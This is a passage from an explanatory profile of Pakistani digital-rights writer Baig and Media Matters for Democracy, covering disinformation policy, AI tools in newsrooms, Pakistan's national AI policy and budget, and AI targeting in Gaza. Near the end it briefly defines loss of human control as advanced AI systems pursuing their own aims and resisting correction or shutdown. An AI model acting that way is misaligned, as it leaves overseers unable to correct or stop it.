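This is a plausible account of the incentives, but the paper doesn't measure them. It has no methods section, gives no monetary figures for the trade in Pakistan and names no clients. Some of the footnotes are also poor. The footnote on clickbait farms in Pakistan and across South Asia links to a Wired story about a newspaper website in Iowa. Another dates an article by Baig in Digital Rights Monitor to 2013, before MMfD existed. The paper also cites pieces he supposedly wrote for Dawn in 2022 and 2023, but his author page there starts in April 2024. One sentence begins "As your presentation notes", evidently a leftover from drafting. Any individual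 fact in the paper is worth checking before repeating it.

The recommendations are more specific than Baig's earlier call for balance:

- Parliament should narrow PECA's definition of disinformation, put content removal under judicial oversight, and ban political advertisements that don't disclose their sponsors and targeting.
- An independent commission, including journalists, technologists and women's groups, should monitor disinformation and coordinate responses during elections.
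- Platforms should stop paying for provably false content, hire more moderators for Urdu and regional languages, give fact-checkers access to data, and share revenue with credible news outlets.
- Civil society groups should help newsrooms set up verification desks and keep a public archive of viral falsehoods.

Disclosing who paid for an advertisement looks the most workable of these proposals, since it doesn't require a ruling on whether the advertisement is true. Cutting off money for false content is harder because someone has to decide what is false. Baig objects to the government having that power, but this proposal would give it to the platforms, whose control over speech he has called more dangerous than the state's. The revenue-sharing proposal would also benefit the news organisations that MMfD works with.

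### AI inside the newsroom

By then Baig was also writing about AI as a tool for journalists. *AI, friend or foe for journalism?* (Baig, 2025) opened with the American technology site CNET, which published AI-written personal finance articles in 2023 without telling readers. The articles contained wrong calculations and plagiarism, and CNET's editors initially missed the mistakes. Baig still thought newsrooms should use AI to transcribe interviews, search archives and find patterns in thousands of documents, so long as it helped reporters and didn't replace them.

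In *Journalism after AI*, published in Dawn in December 2025, he argued that as governments use AI to make decisions about policing or welfare, journalists will need to learn how to find out who designed a system, what assumptions it is built on and whose rights it affects. He called this algorithmic auditing. He worried that "there will be too few trained journalists" able to investigate AI, not that AI would make journalists irrelevant.

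Besides training, an auditor needs to see the system, or at least its rules and a good sample of its decisions. Pakistani authorities don't reliably answer requests for information, as MMfD found with the PTA in 2017. Without that access, a skilled reporter can still learn something by comparing what happens to similar people, but would need many cases.

### Can in-house tools eliminate errors?

In the May column, Baig wrote that MMfD was helping newsrooms build their own AI systems, seeking to "eliminate the risk of errors and hallucinations" like those at CNET. A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system makes up and presents as fact.

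This is too strong, even as an aim. In his own example, the AI engine that went wrong was one CNET had designed internally.

The risk would remain even if MMfD built its own tool, because owning it wouldn't change how the underlying model produces sentences. In April 2025 MMfD was in the early stages of building a Smart News Assistant, a research tool for reporters. A journalist would type a question, and the system would search newspaper archives and official statistics, then pass the relevant passages to a language model to write the answer. Digital Rights Monitor named Meta's Llama 3 as the kind of model it would use. Giving a model real documents should reduce invention, but the search can fetch the wrong passage, the archive may contain old mistakes, and the model can misread what it receives.

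Six months after the column, MMfD took a more cautious position in *Standards for AI in Journalism* (2025). It recommends newsroom-specific systems because they handle local context better and keep data secure. But it explains that models predict likely words, whether or not they are true, and tells newsrooms to treat everything the models produce as "unverified drafts". Baig, who wrote the foreword, warned in his December column that generative systems "will hallucinate, remix, misattribute".

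Purpose-built tools still had this problem in 2026. In June NewsGuard, an American media-ratings firm that specialises in checking facts, released a chatbot that it marketed as a personal fact-checker. Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Released An AI ‘Fact-Checker’*, reported that the chatbot made basic errors about names and dates. His outlet, the Washington Free Beacon, is conservative and mainly objected to the chatbot's answers about gender, so its test wasn't neutral, but mistakes about names and dates are easy to check.

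There are better arguments for building tools in-house. In *Understanding the AI revolution* (Hussain, 2026), the digital strategist Shaheryar Popalzai said that commercial AI represents South Asia poorly and that reporters shouldn't upload sensitive material to servers they don't control. A newsroom could accept both points and still have an editor check every answer.

### What MMfD has done with AI

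The training is the best documented part of this work. Baig led a workshop on AI in the creative industries at the University of Central Punjab in Lahore on 29 and 30 October 2024, and a session for its teaching staff on AI in academic work on 26 and 27 December. In May 2025, MMfD advertised a refresher course in Islamabad for journalists on disinformation, including images altered with AI.

MMfD also runs the Sahafi Summit, a journalism conference named after the Urdu word for "journalist". It announced the second summit for 21 to 23 November 2024 in Lahore, with Beaconhouse National University and an association of media academics. Digital Rights Monitor reported on 16 December that the summit had ended, so it may have taken place later than planned.

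The 2025 summit, at the University of the Punjab, was about AI. One panellist, who heads the opinion desk at The News, described it in *Sahafi vs AI?* (The News, 2025). Speakers on a trade union panel worried about job losses. She thought transcribers and translators had already felt the effects, but she was more concerned about "deskilling", where young journalists never learn to interview, verify or edit because a chatbot does it for them. Baig writes less about this risk in his columns, and tools that take over routine work could make it worse.

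MMfD launched its AI standards on 13 November, the last day of the summit, which the European Union and UNESCO supported. The standards require newsrooms to have a named editor approve anything made with AI and to tell readers about its use. Newsrooms should also log which model they used, why they used it and who checked the result. They should appoint a senior editor to oversee AI and keep confidential material out of external systems that might store it.

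A month earlier, MMfD had published Project DISINFO, a broader set of newsroom rules that also requires a policy on AI. *Project Disinfo Standards in Newsrooms* acknowledges that owner interference, lack of time and high staff turnover could all prevent newsrooms from following the rules. The same obstacles apply to the AI standards, which ask newsrooms to keep logs and take on new oversight duties, although most of the journalists surveyed in 2023 were checking their own work.

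In June 2025 MMfD launched Sahafat.AI, a programme to build AI systems with three large news organisations before the end of the year. The first was Samaa Digital, according to Digital Rights Monitor's *As AI Enters Newsrooms, MMfD Launches ‘Sahafat.AI’ to Put Journalists in Control* (2025). MMfD planned to study how Samaa's newsroom worked, then develop tools and train staff. Samaa TV has reported a workshop with MMfD on verifying news, which confirms that the two have worked together but not that they built anything. It is unclear whether Samaa ever received a working system, who the other two partners were, or whether the Smart News Assistant got beyond early development. Facter is the only newsroom tool announced by MMfD that is known to have gone into use.

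There are fewer signs of activity in 2026. Digital Rights Monitor's *Standards for Ethical AI Use in Pakistani Newsrooms Launched at Sahafi Summit* (2025) reported that MMfD had promised to begin consulting the industry early in the year on how to adopt the AI standards. In February Baig described a three-phase plan to Hussain. Newsrooms would first get to know AI, and MMfD would then work with their managers and editors on strategy and, in the last phase, on how to make money. He spoke of the second and third phases in the future tense. He also warned that AI would soon take the easy traffic that Pakistani news sites get from weather reports and exchange rates.

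In July 2026, the newest item on Media Matters for Democracy's home page was the course from May 2025. The organisation may simply not have updated the page, since Digital Rights Monitor was publishing new articles as late as 30 October 2026.

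## What does he argue about AI in government, war and national dependence?

Since April 2025, Baig has written a series of columns for Dawn about how governments and armies depend on AI. He worries that Pakistan will run public services on foreign systems it can't inspect, and that soldiers will use AI to choose targets without anyone answering for the deaths.

### The National AI Policy 2025

Pakistan's federal cabinet approved the Ministry of IT & Telecom's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2025) on 31 July 2025. It promises a national AI fund, research centres in the main cities, a network of computing centres, and AI in health, education, farming and policing. Baig reviewed the policy five weeks later in his Dawn column "AI crossroads". He liked its ambition, but he thought it was vague about execution, took the sharing of government data for granted, ignored the politics of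 computer chips, and invoked rights without saying how it would protect them.

On execution he is half right. He complained of too little operational detail, unclear funding and unrealistic timelines. The policy does have dates: it ends with a matrix of 26 targets, each with a deadline and a lead body. But 22 of the deadlines fall before the end of 2026, within 17 months of the cabinet's approval, and several targets contradict the rest of the text:

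| Target | Main text | Action matrix |
|---|---|---|
| People trained in AI | 200,000 a year | 1 million by 2027 |
| Companies testing products in a regulatory "sandbox" by 2027 | 20 in one clause, 50 in another | 50 |
| Academic institutions with access to data and computing | 100 | 150, by 2025 in one row and 2026 in another |
| AI patents | 400 a year | 2,000 in one column, 1,000 in the next |

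Training a million people at 200,000 a year takes five years. That is consistent with the 2030 date in other accounts of the policy, but not with the matrix. The policy reserves at least 30% of an existing state research fund for AI and caps some grants, but it doesn't give a cost for most of its targets.

Baig's point about government data is stronger. He wrote that the policy assumes ministries and provincial departments can quickly digitise and share their data, although their systems are fragmented. One of its progress indicators is a mechanism for real-time sharing between the tax authority, the national identity database, the water and power authority, hospitals, schools and ministries. The policy doesn't explain who would make them cooperate. At a discussion in August 2025, which Dawn reported, someone from the think tank Tabadlab said the problem was "integrating and using tech",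 not the technology itself. Individual institutions can digitise their own records, but sharing data between them is a different task. By July 2026 the Supreme Court had scanned the files of all 44,995 of its pending cases, according to Freedom Network's *Digital Pakistan Monitor* (2026).

Baig was right that the policy has no plan for dealing with export controls on chips, which it doesn't mention. He went too far in suggesting that it has no plans for resilience, because it includes a national grid of computing centres and a goal of reducing dependence on imported technology. But those centres need GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, and the policy doesn't cover where Pakistan would get them if the United States refused a licence.

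His criticism about rights needs the most qualification. The policy makes fairly concrete promises: a public register of the AI systems that government bodies use, impact assessments for high-impact systems, human oversight of risky uses, and outside audits with redress when a decision goes wrong. However, none of the 26 targets covers the register, the assessments or the audits, so they have no deadlines. Digital Rights Foundation's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy 2025* (2025), a clause-by-clause critique, adds that the policy doesn't define "high risk" or say who is responsible when an AI system causes harm.

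The policy places the proposed regulator, an AI Directorate, under the National Commission for Personal Data Protection. But only a draft data protection bill would create that commission, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), and parliament hadn't passed the bill when the cabinet approved the policy.

Usama Khilji, who directs the digital rights group Bolo Bhi, criticised the policy in Dawn a day before Baig did. In *Governing AI* (2025) he shared Baig's concern about privacy but paid more attention to how the government had made the policy and whom it might leave out. He objected that parliament never debated it, that 1,482 government schools in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa reportedly have no computer lab to teach AI in, and that it does not address AI-made abuse of women. He also pointed out that the AI Directorate would issue guidelines on "fake news",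 which could overlap with the work of the new PECA regulator. Baig didn't raise this, although state control over false information is one of his oldest subjects.

### The checklist of June 2026

Baig turned from criticism to proposals in *Pakistan's AI checklist* (2026), his latest known column. Pakistan can't match the largest technology companies, so he first recommends that it use global tools where they help and build sovereign capacity where dependence becomes dangerous. He uses "sovereign capacity" to mean the ability to power, host, adapt, audit and govern AI systems, whoever first built them. He has in mind public services and other sensitive government work, though he doesn't say exactly where dependence becomes dangerous.

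The government has announced 2,000 megawatts of electricity for Bitcoin mining and AI data centres, and Baig objects to treating the two as the same priority. He favours solar power, with storage and grid backup, because it is cheap and quick to build and doesn't depend on imported fuel.

Data centres run all night, so the storage would have to be large. A 100-megawatt centre uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. If solar panels produce the equivalent of five hours of full output a day, the centre needs 480 megawatts of them, plus batteries to store most of the energy for the evening and night. Umer (2026), in *The High Stakes of Pakistan’s Push for AI Sovereignty*, would start with Pakistan's existing power stations, which can generate more than 46,000 megawatts. Some of that capacity is idle at times. Using it may be cheaper at first, though some of the plants burn imported fuel.

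Pakistan can buy ordinary consumer GPUs, but the advanced chips in AI data centres can require a US export licence. Baig therefore wants the Foreign Office to negotiate for access, instead of leaving this to vendors and individual ministries. Pakistan is starting from a low base. Umer counts about 3,000 GPUs in a single AI data centre in Karachi. In July 2026 the deputy prime minister signed an agreement in Shanghai that made Pakistan a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a form of technology diplomacy that doesn't secure US export licences.

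The data centres also need suitable sites. Baig points to China's "Eastern Data, Western Computing" programme, which plans data centres around land, power, connections and demand. He mentions water only in passing, but it could rule out some obvious locations. The International Bar Association's *Navigating AI’s water footprint under Pakistan’s legal and environmental framework* reports that Lahore's water table drops by nearly a metre a year, and that humid air in Karachi makes evaporative cooling less efficient. Khilji wanted compulsory environmental assessments for data centres.

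The rest of the checklist is about people and data. Baig wants universities to get research grants and shared GPU clusters, so that students learn to build models as well as use foreign ones. He wants the state to digitise its records in health, education, farming and the courts. He also calls for a data protection law that requires consent, limits the use of data to a stated purpose, anonymises records, provides for audits and remedies, and keeps some data out of AI training. Although he puts the law near the end of the column, he recognises that it should come before the training, and complains that Pakistan is doing things in the opposite order.

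### How the checklist would work in a hospital

Suppose a public hospital wants software that flags possible tuberculosis on chest X-rays. It could send each image to a foreign company's cloud or run an open model on its own computers. Baig's rule favours running the model locally, because the images are sensitive and doctors would come to rely on the service. The hospital wouldn't need much equipment, since a model for one kind of image can run on an ordinary GPU. Umer, a clinician at Aga Khan University Hospital, recommends small, locally hosted models for Pakistan generally.

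The harder problems are about data and responsibility. Many of the old records may be on paper. Patients agreed to X-rays for their treatment, so the hospital would need their consent or some other legal basis to train software on the images. A patient with a rare illness in a small district may be identifiable even after names are removed, and the Digital Rights Foundation warns that insurers could exploit medical data. If the software misses a case, the patient needs to know whether the hospital, the doctor or the supplier is responsible.

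Baig asks for audits and remedies, but not for safety tests before use or a rule on liability. A technology founder had asked for such tests and a liability rule in Dawn a month earlier, in *AI guardrails* (2026). She doubts that Pakistan will soon build models that rival the most advanced ones, and concentrates on the harm that imported models can do. Her example is a banking app that refuses a loan to a farmer because he has no credit history, though he has worked the same land for 30 years and always paid his debts in cash. In the hospital, her requirements would matter more than solar power or chip diplomacy. Baig's order of priorities, with electricity near the top, suits a government planning national data centres better than an institution buying one system.

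### The budget and the missing law

Baig wrote in a column published on 12 June 2026 that the 2026–27 budget would show whether Pakistan was serious about AI. The government issued its budget documents the same day.

The National AI Ecosystem Development Programme was a five-year plan costing about $1 billion. The IT ministry first proposed 28.8 billion rupees for its first year, according to PhoneWorld's *Govt Unveils $1bn National AI Plan, Rs70bn Digital Connectivity Push*. By early June the proposal was down to 1 billion rupees, or 0.35% of the programme's estimated cost of 283 billion, as ProPakistani reported in *Govt's Flagship Rs. 283 Billion AI Program Gets Just Rs. 1 Billion* (2026). The budget allocated 185 million rupees, about 0.07% of the estimated cost, according to *Govt allocates over Rs 19.58 bln for IT division in PSDP* by the state news agency, APP.

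An existing AI initiative received another 525 million rupees. Two technology parks, in Islamabad and Karachi, together received 10.6 billion, more than half of the 19.58 billion for IT projects. CW Pakistan (2026) reported that the ministry had asked for 71.84 billion in all. Punjab's provincial government was more generous, proposing 2 billion for AI infrastructure, according to APP's *Punjab govt unveils major IT, digital governance initiatives in budget 2026-27*.

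The government helped with the foreign half of Baig's hybrid by cutting the advance tax on foreign card payments from 5% to 0.5%, which makes cloud services from abroad cheaper (APP, *Federal Budget advances Ministry of IT & Telecom’s vision for Digital Nation*). But tariffs and duties on key equipment for connecting homes and offices to fibre stayed at around 70%, according to Dawn's *2026-27 Budget* (2026). The federal government did badly by Baig's test, although private investors could still pay for data centres. These figures come from the budget as ministers presented it, before parliament voted.

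The budget also included 65 million rupees for a project that helps IT exporters meet standards based on European data protection rules. Pakistan had no comparable law. The government drafted a bill in 2023 and completed the consultation, but parliament had yet to pass it, according to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). On 24 August 2026, The Express Tribune published Saifullah Khan's call for such a law, *Pakistan can no longer wait for personal data protection law* (2026).

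Meanwhile, the government had other plans for data. Babar Khan (2026), in *Pakistan Digital Authority to oversee data governance under proposed national policy*, reported that the state authority would play a central role in managing it. Freedom Network's July digest records a plan to move public and private data from foreign servers to local data centres.

Moving data to Pakistan without a data protection law would make it harder for foreign governments and companies to reach, but easier for a state that has blocked news sites and prosecuted journalists. Baig wants citizens to have rights over their data as part of sovereign capacity, but he doesn't specify in his checklist which independent body would enforce those rights against the government.

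### Lavender and the officer who clicks "confirm"

Baig's column *Gaza and AI warfare* (2025) is about Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military has used in Gaza. He argues that if software picks the targets and an officer only clicks "confirm", no one is held to account in practice, though the blame could lie with the developers, the officer, the technology company or the government that paid.

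Yuval Abraham published the original investigation in +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call in April 2024, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that early in the war, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mostly to check that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

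Baig follows the investigation on the 37,000 people and the weak human checks, but he leaves out the military's denial. He writes that a substantial number of those flagged were non-combatants, which is reasonable if the officers were right about the error rate of one in ten, or about 3,700 people. He opens by describing a strike in October 2024 that killed a whole family and attributes it to Lavender, but he doesn't name the family or a source. The investigation can't be his evidence, because it appeared six months before that strike. He also writes of an algorithm "triggering death from the sky", which suggests that the machine launched the attack, whereas the officers described people approving targets.

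Baig is worried about what Khilji, writing in Dawn in April 2026, calls automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without checking it for mistranslations or false patterns. Khilji also reminds Pakistanis that they have seen something similar in the American drone strikes that treated "military age males" as legitimate targets.

Baig overstates the legal gap when he suggests that the Geneva Conventions may be obsolete. The laws of war already require attackers to verify that a target is military, whatever tool suggested it, and a commander who approves a strike in 20 seconds is still responsible for it. Proving a violation is hard because the commander can say he trusted a system with a good track record, and outsiders can't see the system's data or how long he spent reviewing the target. Records of what the system recommended and what the commander checked would help, if a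 court could obtain them.

He also cited the UN secretary-general's call for a binding treaty by 2026 against weapons that operate without meaningful human oversight. No such treaty existed when he wrote.

Even a binding treaty might not cover Lavender, because a human approved the targets. That would depend on whether "meaningful" oversight required officers to have enough time and information to judge for themselves, and the freedom to refuse.

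Pakistan has its own reasons to care about such rules. In September 2025 its defence minister said that one side may have used "autonomous munitions" in the India-Pakistan conflict, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *Pakistan warns against militarization of AI, calls for UN regulation* (2025).

### Technology companies as arms suppliers

*The new war machine* (May 2026) is about the companies that supply armies with AI. Baig begins with President Eisenhower's 1961 warning about a "military-industrial complex", a permanent arms industry with political influence. The US defence department has now made agreements with OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and SpaceX to use AI on classified networks. Baig writes that a cloud company can look purely civilian, while a missile factory is obviously part of the war economy. These companies also host other countries'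 data and supply tools to businesses and newsrooms there.

Baig wants Pakistan to be able to build, audit or at least negotiate over the AI systems it uses. He thinks cutting the country off from this technology is neither realistic nor desirable.

He doesn't give a case in which a company's military work changed how it treated foreign civilians. Umer suggests that dependence could hurt a country in two ways. Political tension could degrade or interrupt a service, and the supplier knows more about how the country uses the system than the country does. Khilji's April column cites technology companies' departure from Russia after it invaded Ukraine to show that companies can act on human rights when they choose to. A government that depends on such companies could also take this as a warning that they might withdraw.

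### Do AI's energy needs draw the US towards Iran and Venezuela?

A month earlier, during the war between Iran and the US and Israel, Baig had asked whether AI was part of the reason for American interest in oil and gas producers. *Age of AI Empires* (2026), which Digital Rights Monitor republished from Dawn, compares AI to the early railways, which were a poor investment on paper but gave their owners control over movement and trade. AI data centres need constant power, and new nuclear reactors take years to build, so for now AI companies rely heavily on natural gas. Baig asks whether this need for gas is pulling the United States back towards Iran and Venezuela, and says these "are not assertions, but questions".

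AI's demand for energy probably doesn't explain Washington's quarrels with Iran and Venezuela, at least not in the direct way Baig suggests. The United States is the world's largest producer of natural gas and exports more than it imports, so its data centres don't need Iranian gas. Venezuela's main attraction is oil, which generates less than 1% of American electricity. Baig himself mentions President Trump's push to expand domestic gas production, which is evidence against his theory. The quarrels with both countries also began long before the AI boom, and timing alone is weak evidence.

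His other suggestion, that the US wants to outmanoeuvre China, is more plausible, because China has been the main buyer of both countries' oil. But the US and China would be rivals even without data centres. Statements from officials or internal documents giving AI as a reason for American policy would be better evidence of a link.

The column's argument about Pakistan is stronger. Baig cites an estimate that solar power has saved the country more than $12 billion in oil and gas imports since 2018, and argues that it could power Pakistani AI too. Pakistan would still depend on foreign suppliers, since it is one of the world's largest importers of solar panels, as Bazilian and Chattopadhyay note in *Pakistan's Solar Surge* (2026). But a solar panel works for decades without the daily supply of fuel that a gas plant needs.

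### Which AI risks does he write about?

Baig's columns cover risks besides deepfakes, including discrimination, the misuse of personal data, surveillance, automated targeting, and dependence on a few powerful companies. In Dawn in December 2025, he added that journalists who hand too much judgement to AI could bring its biases into their editorial choices. In nearly all of these cases, the danger comes from people who misuse AI or rely on it too much.

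None of his five columns on government, war and dependence discusses what AI safety researchers usually mean by loss of human control, where advanced systems pursue their own aims and people can't correct them or shut them down. He comes closest in the Gaza column, where he warns against letting machines "decide who lives or dies", but there an army has chosen to delegate the decision and could take it back. In "AI crossroads" he mainly presents cars, drones and infrastructure that learn and act on their own as progress, and he worries that Pakistan isn't ready for it.
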